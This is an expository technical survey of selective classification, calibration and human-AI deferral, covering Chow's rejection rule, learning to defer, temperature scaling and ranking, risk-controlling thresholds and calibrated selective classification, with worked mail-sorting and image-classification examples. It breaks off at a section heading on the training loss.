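# Selective classification, calibration and human-AI collaboration: how they relate and where they overlap

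## Abstention, calibrated confidence and deferral to a person: definitions and basic rules

A model that sorts cases into categories will get some of them wrong, so its users have to decide which answers to act on. Three areas of machine learning research address this problem. Researchers in selective classification study models that may decline to answer. Calibration researchers check whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Part of the research on human-AI collaboration looks at how to split cases between a model and a person. All of this work depends on a confidence score, a number attached to each prediction and used to decide whether to keep it. A score that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

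Mail sorting is a simple example of deferral to a person. In the 1990s, the United States Postal Service's sorting machines could read fewer than half of addresses. They now read about 99%, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Images of illegible addresses go to a centre in Salt Lake City, which receives about 2.3 million of them a day and employs more than 730 people. When a machine has a best guess at an address, the Postal Service can either act on the guess or pay a clerk to read the address. Medicine has begun to use the same arrangement. In a Utah pilot described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, an AI renews prescriptions for 190 common medications and by design passes uncertain cases to physicians.

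### Coverage, calibration and ranking

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a rule that accepts or rejects each of its answers. The rule is usually a cut-off on the confidence score. For a neural network, this score is often the largest probability it assigns to any label. A selective classifier abstains when it gives no answer, and defers when it abstains and passes the case to a named decision-maker, here a person.

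Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. If a machine gives an answer for 900 of 1,000 envelopes and 882 of those answers are correct, its coverage is 90% and its selective accuracy is 98%. Selective risk is the error rate on the answered cases, here 2%. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, raises selective accuracy. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off.

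Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a hundred predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. Formally, among answers with confidence p, the proportion of correct ones should be p, for every value of p. No finite sample can settle that for every value, so researchers usually group answers with similar confidence into bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

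ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose 600 answers fall in a bin with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and 400 in a bin with average confidence 0.65 and accuracy 0.70. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05, even though the model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

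Grouping answers into bins by confidence can hide calibration errors. If half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.75 and are right 85% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.85 and are right 75% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, and the bin adds nothing to the measured calibration error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) instead sorts cases by predicted probability and treats neighbours in the list as two draws with roughly the same underlying chance.

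Ranking requires only that answers more likely to be right get higher scores, whatever the scores' actual values. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this condition as almost the same as calibration, up to a monotonic transformation. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for uninformative scores and 1 for perfect separation.

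*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that a confidence score can be calibrated without separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, and vice versa. For example, a machine that assigns 0.70 to every envelope and reads 70% of them correctly has an ECE of zero. But its score can't help choose which envelopes to hand over to a person, because any cut-off accepts all of them or none, and setting aside a random half leaves accuracy unchanged.

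Now imagine a machine whose chance of being right is 0.96 on typed addresses, 0.90 on neat handwriting and 0.70 on scrawl, but whose confidence scores are exactly half those figures (0.48, 0.45 and 0.35). The scores rank the three kinds of mail correctly, so a manager who wants the machine to handle only its safest half of the mail can take the top-scoring half. But the scores are far too low as probabilities. If the three kinds of mail are equally common, the ECE is about 0.43.

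Whether the constant 0.70 counts as calibrated depends on how finely one groups the cases. Suppose half of that machine's mail is typed, where it is right 90% of the time, and half is handwritten, where it is right 50% of the time. Then 0.70 is correct for the mail as a whole but wrong for each kind. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of the cases, which requires the stated probability to equal the average true probability within each group. If all cases form one group, the constant passes. If every distinct input forms its own group, only the true probabilities pass, and these also rank the cases correctly. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups at once, lies between these extremes. Ordinary confidence calibration groups cases by the score itself. It guarantees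 that answers scored 0.9 are right more often than answers scored 0.7, but very easy and very hard cases may still share the same 0.7.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out where to set the cut-off while studying machines that read characters on cheques. Agrawala (1977) reprinted Chow's two papers on the subject, from 1957 and 1970, in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Both papers treat rejection as another possible decision with its own penalty.

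Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. For a given input, write p for the probability of the most likely label. Answering with that label costs 1 − p on average, and no other label does better. Abstaining costs c. The model should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most c, which is to say when

p ≥ 1 − c.

If a misdelivered letter costs five dollars and having a clerk handle it costs one, then c is 0.2 and the machine should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The 1957 paper also allows a separate cost for each kind of mistake, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

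Every case the rule accepts has an error probability of at most c, so the selective risk cannot exceed c. With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the model never abstains when c is 0.5 or higher.

Chow's 1970 paper illustrates the trade-off with two equally common classes. Measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one class and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the other. Only measurements between 0.5 and 1 are ambiguous. This range contains three eighths of all cases, and within it the narrower class has a probability of two thirds. With c at 0.2, the model rejects every case in this range, which leaves a coverage of 62.5% and no errors. With c at 0.4, it accepts all cases and gets 12.5% of them wrong.

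### Why a fixed threshold presupposes calibration

The derivation uses the true probability p, but a real model supplies only a score s. If the score is all we know about a case, the average loss from answering is one minus the accuracy of answers with that score. For a calibrated score, this is exactly 1 − s, and answering when s is at least 1 − c gives the lowest average loss of any rule based on the score alone. For a miscalibrated score, the same threshold is wrong. Suppose an overconfident model is right on only 70% of the answers it scores at 0.85. If c, the loss from abstaining, is 0.2, the model answers those cases at an average loss of 0.30 when abstaining would have resulted in a loss of 0.20. The machine with halved scores makes the opposite error. None of its scores reaches 0.8, so it abstains on every envelope, including the typed ones it reads almost perfectly.

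This kind of overconfidence was common in practice. Guo and colleagues compared a small 1998 network design with a 110-layer one on the same image task. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Chow's 1970 paper proves that one can compute the error rate at any threshold from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers, provided the probabilities are right. Because designers seldom know the true distributions, Chow suggested what amounts to a calibration check, in which they compare the observed error-reject curve with the curve that the assumed probabilities imply and revise the model if the two disagree.

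But the rule does not need full calibration. With c at 0.2, it only needs to know whether the true probability is above or below 0.8, so confusing 0.78 with 0.82 changes the decision while confusing 0.88 with 0.96 does not. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to avoid estimating the probabilities at all. If the scores are distorted but still in the right order, moving the cut-off corrects the decisions. For the machine with halved numbers, the correct cut-off is 0.40. A single cut-off is not enough when the distortion varies between classes, for example when a model is overconfident about sevens and underconfident about ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each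 class.

A designer can also set a cut-off without treating the score as a probability. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish Chow's problem, which assigns a penalty to abstention, from two others. The designer can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. In both of these, the designer uses held-out labelled cases to choose the cut-off. To answer 80% of the mail, for instance, the designer finds the score that 80% of the held-out envelopes exceed. Only the order of the scores matters here, so recalibration that preserves the order cannot improve the choice of cases at a given coverage, a point that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) develops.

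*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* tests such a cut-off on an image classifier. The target risk was 15%, and an algorithm used validation images to choose a cut-off that guaranteed this target with a chosen level of statistical confidence. On new images of the same kind, the risk stayed close to the target or below it, but on corrupted images the guarantee began to fail. A ranking-based cut-off therefore doesn't need calibrated scores, but it still depends on future cases resembling the ones used to set it.

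### Deferring to a particular person

Chow sent rejected cases to "rescan or manual inspection" and assigned each the same penalty, but a person is more accurate on some cases than on others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the constant penalty with one based on the mistakes of the person who receives the case. The system has a classifier and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person answers. Training both from examples of the person's decisions is called learning to defer.

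The best rule follows from the same kind of comparison as before. Write p again for the chance that the model's best answer is right, and h for the chance that the person is right on this particular input. Keeping the case costs 1 − p on average and passing it on costs 1 − h. The rejector should therefore defer when

h > p.

If h = p, the choice makes no difference. If asking the person also carries a penalty a, the condition becomes h − a > p. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person's accuracy is the same on every input and known in advance. With h = 1 − c for every input, the rejector defers exactly when p is below 1 − c.

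The two rules part ways as soon as the person's accuracy varies. Suppose clerks get about 80% of deferred envelopes right, so that c = 0.2 looks like a fair price, and suppose that their time is free. Two kinds of envelope might then look like this:

| Envelope | Model's chance of being right | Clerk's chance of being right | Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged ZIP code | 0.70 | 0.60 | Abstain | Model answers |
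| Unusual handwriting | 0.90 | 0.97 | Model answers | Defer to the clerk |

Chow's rule abstains on the smudged ZIP code because the model falls below 0.80, even though the clerk will do worse. The model meets that threshold on the unusual handwriting, so the rule keeps the case, although the clerk would have done better. In a stream with equal numbers of the two, the model alone gets 80% right and the clerk alone gets 78.5%. The deferral rule gets 83.5% right, an example of complementarity, in which a team does better than either of its members. Chow's rule, with its abstentions sent to the clerk, gets 75% right, which is worse than either the model or the clerk alone.

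Ranking the model's own answers well is no longer enough for a decision like this. The rejector compares the model's probability of being correct with the clerk's, so both have to be on the same scale. Halving the model's probabilities keeps their ranking but turns 0.90 into 0.45, so the rejector would choose a clerk at 0.60 who is in fact much less accurate. Adjusting a single cut-off cannot fix this, because the model has to be compared with the clerk's accuracy, which changes from one envelope to the next. Knowing the clerk's average accuracy does not help much either, since both of Chow's mistakes in the table come from using an average in place of 0.60 and 0.97.

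A person with the same information as the best possible model cannot be more accurate than it. Nalisnick and colleagues write the person's chance of being right as an average of the true label probabilities, weighted by how often the person picks each label. This average cannot exceed the largest of those probabilities, and the best possible model always picks the label with the largest. To be more accurate than that model, a person needs something outside the model's input, such as a doctor's knowledge of a patient from years of treating them. Actual models fall short of the best possible one, so a person can be more accurate than they are even with the same information.

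A rejector has to learn p and h, or at least which is larger, from past cases. Ideally, training would minimise the team's number of errors, but that count changes in jumps as the model's parameters change, so it is very hard to minimise directly. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024, *AI, Meet Human*). A surrogate loss is consistent if its exact minimiser also minimises the true error. Mozannar and Sontag proved consistency for a loss that treats deferral as one extra label, and later researchers altered its form to get better-calibrated estimates of the person's accuracy. Theorists also call some surrogate losses "calibrated", meaning roughly that minimising the loss at each input yields the best decision there. That sense is unrelated to matching probabilities to frequencies, and from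 here on "calibrated" always describes probabilities.

### Three ways for a person and a model to work together

Deferral is only one way for a person and a model to work together. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three workflows. In AI assistance, by far the most popular, the person makes every decision after seeing the model's output, as a radiologist might with software that analyses scans. In combination, the person and the model both answer, and a formula merges their answers. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, by combining classifications from volunteers and a neural network. In delegation, either the person or the model answers each case alone. In online content moderation, for example, a model often catches the obviously prohibited posts and people judge the ambiguous ones.

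A method from Kerrigan and colleagues combines a model's probabilities with a person's answer by using that person's past error rates. Suppose a model gives a digit a 0.6 chance of being a one and a 0.4 chance of being a seven, and a clerk reads it as a seven. In past records, this clerk read 90% of true sevens and 20% of true ones as sevens. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the seven and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the one, so the merged probability of a seven is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 75%. The calculation assumes that, for a given true digit, the clerk's mistakes are unrelated to the model's output, which is false if, for example, a smudge misleads both.

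Punzi and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, using melanoma screening as their running example. Under human oversight, a dermatologist accepts or rejects the machine's reading of each image. Under learning to abstain, which includes learning to defer, an orchestrator assigns each image to the machine or the dermatologist. Under what they call learning together, the machine also communicates its reasoning, and the dermatologist can correct it over several rounds. These arrangements leave different amounts of work for the person. A dermatologist who oversees the machine still looks at every image, as does one whose reading goes into a combined answer, whereas delegation can let the machine handle most images alone.

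## Whether recalibrating an image classifier's scores improves its abstention

An image classifier that handles most images alone needs a score to identify those it should leave to someone else. Neural networks are often overconfident, so engineers commonly recalibrate them after training by using held-out labelled images to fit a correction to their scores, without changing the network itself. The most popular correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs (logits) by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. This usually brings the probabilities closer to the observed accuracy, but researchers have disagreed about whether it also improves the choice of images to set aside. The most detailed treatment so far is *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, October 2025).

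### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with an oracle that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly. The oracle has a selective accuracy of 100% at any coverage up to 80%. Beyond that, only wrong answers remain, so at 90% coverage its selective accuracy is 800/900, or 88.9%. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the oracle's selective accuracy at coverage c is 1 if c is at most a, and a/c otherwise.

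The selective classification gap at coverage c is the oracle's selective accuracy minus the real classifier's. If the network in the example gets 94% of its 500 most confident answers right, its gap at 50% coverage is 0.06. The average gap over all coverage levels is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC), which is zero for a classifier that matches the oracle at every level.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

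gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + training and shift error

Bayes noise comes from inherently ambiguous images. If a blurred animal is equally likely to be a dog or a wolf, even the best possible classifier will be wrong half the time. Approximation error arises when the network is too simple to learn the best possible rule. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong images. It equals the classifier's accuracy on the share c of images it truly has the best chance of getting right, minus its accuracy on the images it actually accepts. Statistical noise comes from measuring all this on a limited number of test images, and halving it takes four times as many. The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift, which is any difference between the training images and the images the classifier is used on.

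Only the ranking term depends directly on how the score orders the images, and a classifier can have a large gap without any ranking error. Suppose a network has an 80% chance of being right on every image. No ordering is better than any other, so the ranking error is zero. But the gap at 80% coverage is still 0.20, because the oracle selects images using the actual outcomes and accepts only those the network classified correctly.

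The five terms do not add up exactly to the gap, so they are a rough guide to where it comes from. Rabanser and Papernot describe approximation error as the classifier's shortfall from the best possible one on the accepted images. Bayes noise and approximation error would then together equal the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap, so adding the ranking error counts part of the shortfall twice. Their formula for approximation error also doesn't match this description. It gives zero for a two-class model that always predicts the class labelled 1, however inaccurate that prediction is. Neither problem affects their argument about recalibration, which needs only the definition of the gap.

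### Strictly increasing corrections and binning

Which images a classifier accepts at a given coverage depends only on the order of their scores. A strictly increasing correction preserves that order, so it changes the cut-off but not the accepted images, the selective accuracy or the gap, however much it improves the ECE.

Histogram binning is a less clear case. It divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy measured in its bin on held-out images. Rabanser and Papernot first list it among the corrections that preserve the order of the scores and leave the accepted images unchanged, but a few paragraphs later they warn against it because it destroys the order within each bin.

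The two passages use different senses of "preserving order". If accuracy rises from each bin to the next, binning never puts a lower-scoring image above a higher-scoring one, but it gives many images the same score. For example, if the classifier is right on 90 of the upper 100 images in a bin and 80 of the lower 100, all 200 get a score of 0.85. Binning makes no difference if the coverage target is met by accepting all of them or none. If 100 must be accepted, choosing those with the highest original scores gets 90 right, whereas choosing at random among the tied images gets 85 right on average. The first passage is therefore correct only for cut-offs that fall between bins. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase to the scores, creates ties on each flat step in the same way. Plain histogram binning can also reverse the order of two whole bins if the upper one happens to have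 the lower held-out accuracy.

### How temperature scaling can reorder images

Temperature scaling preserves the order of the logits within each image, so it never changes the predicted label. With three or more labels, however, it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Here is an example with three labels, where T is the number that divides the logits:

| Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 2 |
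|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| 1.2, 0, −8.8 | 0.768 | 0.643 |

At T = 1 a selective classifier would accept the first image before the second, and at T = 2 it would do the opposite. The top probability can be written as

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d / T)),

where the sum runs over the other labels and d is how far each one's logit lies below the top. The first image has two rivals, both 2 below the top. The second has one close rival, 1.2 below, and another so far behind that it hardly counts. Raising T strengthens every rival, and the first image has two that matter, so its confidence falls faster. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.15. With only two labels there is a single rival, so the image with the larger lead has the higher confidence at every temperature.

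Once two images' confidences have crossed, the images can stay in the new order over a wide range of temperatures, as this pair does at every T above 1.15. Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example but argue that such swaps are rare, because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That conclusion doesn't follow, since the new order can last well beyond the crossing point. How much reordering happens in practice has to be measured experimentally.

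### The CIFAR-100 comparison

Rabanser and Papernot tested four scoring methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They used three networks: a small one with two convolutional layers, an 18-layer ResNet and a larger WideResNet-50. Plain softmax takes the largest probability as the confidence score, and temperature scaling corrects that score. Self-adaptive training works during training instead, by relabelling uncertain examples, and in this version the network also learns an extra "abstain" category. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the work, gives these results, with lower numbers better throughout:

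| Method | Small network: ECE | E-AURC | ResNet-18: ECE | E-AURC | WideResNet-50: ECE | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.019 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.026 |

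The small network is the clearest test. Temperature scaling removed almost all of its calibration error, but the gap (E-AURC) only fell from 0.086 to 0.085. Self-adaptive training left more than ten times as much calibration error as temperature scaling, yet produced a slightly smaller gap. On the two larger networks, temperature scaling improved calibration much less, so its failure to reduce the gap there is weaker evidence. Rabanser and Papernot report the same pattern on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and on StanfordCars, a set of car photographs in 196 categories.

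Deep ensembles had the smallest gap on all three networks, but they required training five networks instead of one. Averaging can reorder images because the five members may agree on one image and disagree on another, even if a single member is equally confident about both. But ensembles and self-adaptive training also change the classifier's answers. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that methods applied during training affect overall accuracy and ranking together, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement is due to better ranking. The choice of network mattered more than any of the scoring methods. With plain softmax, going from the small network to the ResNet cut the E-AURC from 0.086 to 0.033.

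### The earlier disagreement

Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, argued that calibration may make a classifier worse at abstaining. Several of the methods they tested change how the network is trained. Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels, label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong labels, and a third method penalises large logits. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance...*, found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction in models for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

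The 2025 analysis resolves most of the apparent contradiction. Methods that change training produce a different network, which may rank its answers better or worse than the original. Temperature scaling keeps the same network and can reorder images only through the kind of swap shown above. Rabanser and Papernot accept that such swaps have produced small, measurable gains in AUROC. An ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 labels, which probably leaves more room for swaps than the 100 labels in CIFAR-100, although they did not test this. Their analysis doesn't explain why the training methods that Zhu and colleagues studied should make ranking worse when self-adaptive training improved it.

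Other corrections also work less well when there are many categories. Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, point out that histogram binning is usually applied by fitting a separate correction for each category. With 25,000 held-out ImageNet images, each correction is fitted to only 25 positive examples. Vector scaling, which extends temperature scaling by fitting separate parameters for each category, has so many parameters that it overfits the held-out images. Le-Coz and colleagues instead fit one correction to the top probability, based on whether the network's answer is correct. This significantly improved the calibration achieved by several standard methods, including histogram binning.

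According to Rabanser and Papernot, however, the same 2024 study shows that histogram binning, vector scaling and the related Dirichlet scaling consistently worsened the ranking, as measured by AUROC. Ties explain the drop for binning, and overfitting probably explains it for the other two. The finding appears to have changed Rabanser's advice. In his August 2025 thesis, he recommends binning and vector scaling to improve the ranking, but in the October paper he explains why nobody should use them for selective classification.

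### Multicalibration and predicting one's own errors

Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups, is relevant to ranking. The machine that scores every envelope at 0.70 is off by 0.2 both for typed addresses (90% right) and for handwritten ones (50% right). A second model that can tell typing from handwriting could use this miscalibration to predict the machine's errors better than the machine's own score does. It would forecast an error rate of 10% for typed addresses and 50% for handwritten ones, instead of 30% for both. With equal numbers of each, its mean squared error would be 0.17 instead of 0.21. Ranking typed envelopes above handwritten ones and accepting only the typed half would also raise selective accuracy from 70% to 90%.

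Gollakota and colleagues proved a general version of the first connection in *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (2025). They consider a second model that tries to forecast the first one's errors, and define its advantage as the reduction in squared error compared with using the first model's own score. Here the advantage is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, the square of the 0.2 miscalibration in each group. As Rabanser and Papernot restate the theorem, the multicalibration error is at least half the largest advantage that any forecaster in a given family can achieve, and at most the square root of the largest advantage in a slightly wider family. If no forecaster in the family can predict the model's errors better than the model's own score, the model is multicalibrated with respect to the subgroups that the family can recognise.

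Rabanser and Papernot also claim that the ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage) at every coverage level. Their derivation omits a division by the coverage, and the claim fails at low coverage. Suppose a classifier is always right on an easy 1% of images and right on 70% of the rest, but gives all of them a score of about 0.703. A forecaster that recognises the easy images has an advantage of only 0.0009, so the claimed limit on the ranking error is about 0.04. At 1% coverage the actual error is about 0.30, because the best choice is always right and an arbitrary choice is right about 70% of the time. Forecasting errors and ranking are still connected, but a small average advantage does not guarantee a small ranking error for someone who plans to accept only a few images.

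They also tested the idea on real images. For each scoring method, they trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small forecaster, which took the 512 numbers in the ResNet's last internal layer and predicted whether its answer was wrong. On CIFAR-100, the forecaster's advantage over plain softmax and temperature-scaled scores grew as training went on, but its advantage over self-adaptive training and ensembles did not. On StanfordCars it gained substantially over every method except the ensemble, and on CIFAR-10 it gained little over any method. These gains are measured from the end of the first pass through the training data, so the forecaster may still have had an advantage where the gain was near zero. Even so, the two methods over which its advantage did not grow on CIFAR-100 were the same two that had reduced the gap there.

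To test whether better scores are possible, an engineer can train a small model on the network's internal features to predict the network's errors. If it predicts them better than the network's own confidence does, its predictions can serve as the new confidence score. Unlike temperature scaling, they can give different scores to two images that the network scores identically.

### Setting a threshold from held-out errors

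Even if the scores are miscalibrated, a designer with a target selective risk can choose a reliable threshold by counting errors on held-out images. But a threshold may look good by luck, especially if the designer tries a thousand and keeps the best.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, treat choosing an abstention threshold as a statistical testing problem. In their ImageNet example, they aim for a selective risk of at most 15% and allow a 10% probability of exceeding that limit. They use 5,000 labelled images for calibration, which here means choosing a threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001.

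For each threshold, Angelopoulos and colleagues count the accepted images and the errors among them. They compute a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were 15%. Suppose a threshold accepts 4,000 of the 5,000 images. An error rate of 15% would mean about 600 errors. If the classifier makes 590 errors, or 14.75%, the p-value is about 0.33 and the threshold does not pass at the 10% level. If it makes 560, or 14%, the p-value is about 0.04 and the threshold passes. A stricter threshold that accepts only 100 images would need 10 errors or fewer to pass, an error rate of at most 10%, because error rates vary more in small samples. They leave out thresholds that accept fewer than 25 images.

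Testing about a thousand thresholds at the 10% level would let some bad ones pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 10% by the number of thresholds. The classifier could then make only about 515 errors on 4,000 accepted images, an observed error rate of 12.9%. A less conservative method tests the thresholds from the strictest down, in an order fixed before looking at the calibration data, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 10%, because the method can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The designer can then choose the lowest threshold that passed, which has the highest coverage.

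This procedure does not treat the score as a probability. The chosen threshold might be 0.412 on a network whose answers at that score are right 80% of the time, and the guarantee would be the same. The guarantee doesn't require a good ranking either. Earlier methods of this kind assumed that the risk changes in only one direction as the threshold moves, and Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped that assumption. With a poor ranking, however, the procedure accepts fewer images or finds no acceptable threshold. The guarantee applies to the accepted images as a whole, so a classifier can meet the 15% target and still have a much higher error rate in one category.

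### Adding review costs and human error

Learn then Test limits the error rate but does not account for the cost of abstaining. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) takes a related statistical approach that includes the cost of human review. It uses tables instead of images, drawn from 15 public datasets on subjects such as card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. Each dataset has a common class and a rare, costly one.

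The study used conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels. A label enters the set if the model's probability for it clears a cut-off, and held-out cases determine the cut-off so that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. When all classes share one cut-off, the common class largely determines it, and the sets contained the true label for an average of only 30.5% of rare cases. A separate cut-off for each class raised this to 92.2%. The system acts on the label when the set has exactly one, and defers the case to a person when the set has two or none.

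Deferral is worthwhile if each review costs less than the saving from avoided errors divided by the number of reviews. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 and a missed rare case costs 10, as in the experiments. If a fully automatic system makes 90 false alarms and 20 misses on 1,000 cases, its errors cost 290. With deferral, a person reviews 300 of the cases, and the system makes 30 false alarms and 5 misses on the rest, which cost 80. The saving is 210, so the break-even cost is 0.70 per review if reviewers make no mistakes. If 60 of the 300 reviewed cases are rare and reviewers get 10% of each class wrong, their mistakes cost 60 for misses and 24 for false alarms, which lowers the break-even cost to 0.42.

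When Singh and colleagues raised the cost of a miss from 5 to 50, the break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35. Deferral saved money as long as reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of cases. This analysis treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every case, the same simplification that made Chow's rule go wrong on the smudged ZIP codes.

The size of the savings is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Singh and colleagues give the average cost of the standard automatic threshold as 0.340 in a table and 0.510 in the text. In the table, the cost-controlled version of their method defers 71.9% of cases. At a review cost of 0.5, those reviews alone would add 0.36 per case, which is more than the total of 0.313 they report in the text for that review cost. These last two figures are consistent only if the method defers fewer cases when the review cost is higher.

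Their comparison of recalibration methods bears on the earlier question about rescaling. With two classes, a strictly increasing correction shifts the probabilities and the cut-offs together, so the label sets should hardly change. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores, is such a correction, and for random forests and similar models it raised the deferral rate only from 26.2% to 27.4%. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve with flat steps, raised the rate to 41.3%. Ties would have this effect, because when many cases share the score at the cut-off, they all clear it and more sets contain two labels. But according to the accompanying text, isotonic regression lowered deferral for random forests by 6.8 percentage points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

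### What the guarantees assume about future data

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the calibration images are drawn independently from the same source as future images. Singh and colleagues need only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition which means that every ordering of the calibration and new cases is equally likely. Both assumptions fail if, after the designer has set the threshold, a hospital buys a new scanner or fraudsters change their methods. Collecting more calibration data from the old source does not fix this.

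Distribution shift can also damage the ranking itself. Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images degraded by 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and heavy compression. Its E-AURC rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. The designer could use labelled images from the new source to choose a threshold that restores the target error rate, but with a ranking this much worse, the classifier would have to abstain far more often.

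## Abstaining so that the remaining probabilities are well calibrated

Blur, fog and similar corruptions can distort a model's probabilities as well as its ranking, and some users need the probabilities more than the answers. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" is probably correct, but the 30% figure might change the patient's care. An ordinary selective classifier may abstain on this patient because the outcome is uncertain. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) instead propose abstaining when the stated probability is untrustworthy, even if the answer is likely to be right.

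### Selective calibration error

Fisch and colleagues leave the original model unchanged and add a selector, a small second network that accepts or rejects each case. The pair is selectively calibrated if, among accepted cases with a stated probability of p, the event in question happens in a proportion p of them, for every p that occurs. The selective calibration error is the average departure from this:

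selective calibration error = average over accepted cases of | frequency of the event among accepted cases with the same score − score |

With two labels, the event is one of them, such as cancer. With more labels, it is the model's top answer being correct.

Their illustration has two groups of cases, each with stated probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the first group, they are exactly right. In the second, the true probability is higher than the stated one by a fixed amount, but capped at 1. A selector that accepts only the first group removes the calibration error completely.

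Suppose the first group contains 75% of the cases and the fixed amount is 0.2. The selector accepts a first-group case with a stated probability of 0.50, although predicting its label is no better than tossing a coin. It rejects a second-group case with a stated probability of 0.95, although the true probability is 1 and the model's answer is never wrong. A selective classifier that keeps the most confident cases does the opposite with both. With these numbers, the rules compare as follows:

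| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted cases | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 74.5% | 0.045 |
| Accept the most confident cases | 75% | 80.6% | 0.043 |
| Accept the calibrated group | 75% | 75.0% | 0 |

Rejecting a quarter of the cases to improve calibration barely raises accuracy here, while the confidence rule raises accuracy by six percentage points but leaves the calibration error almost unchanged.

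In this example, anyone who can tell the two groups apart could instead add 0.2 to the second group's scores and keep every case. Abstaining makes sense only if the selector can recognise an unreliable score without knowing how to correct it. That seems plausible for new kinds of data, since a selector may detect that an image is unlike anything in the training set but be unable to tell how far off its score is. It can also happen when data are scarce. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises multicalibration methods because they must issue a prediction for every input, even where the evidence can't justify any calibrated prediction.

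Fisch and colleagues prove that for any model and any coverage target, there is a selector that leaves the calibration error no higher than it was without abstention. This guarantee is weak because abstaining may not reduce the error. For example, if every stated probability is 0.1 too low, the error stays the same whichever cases are dropped.

### The training loss

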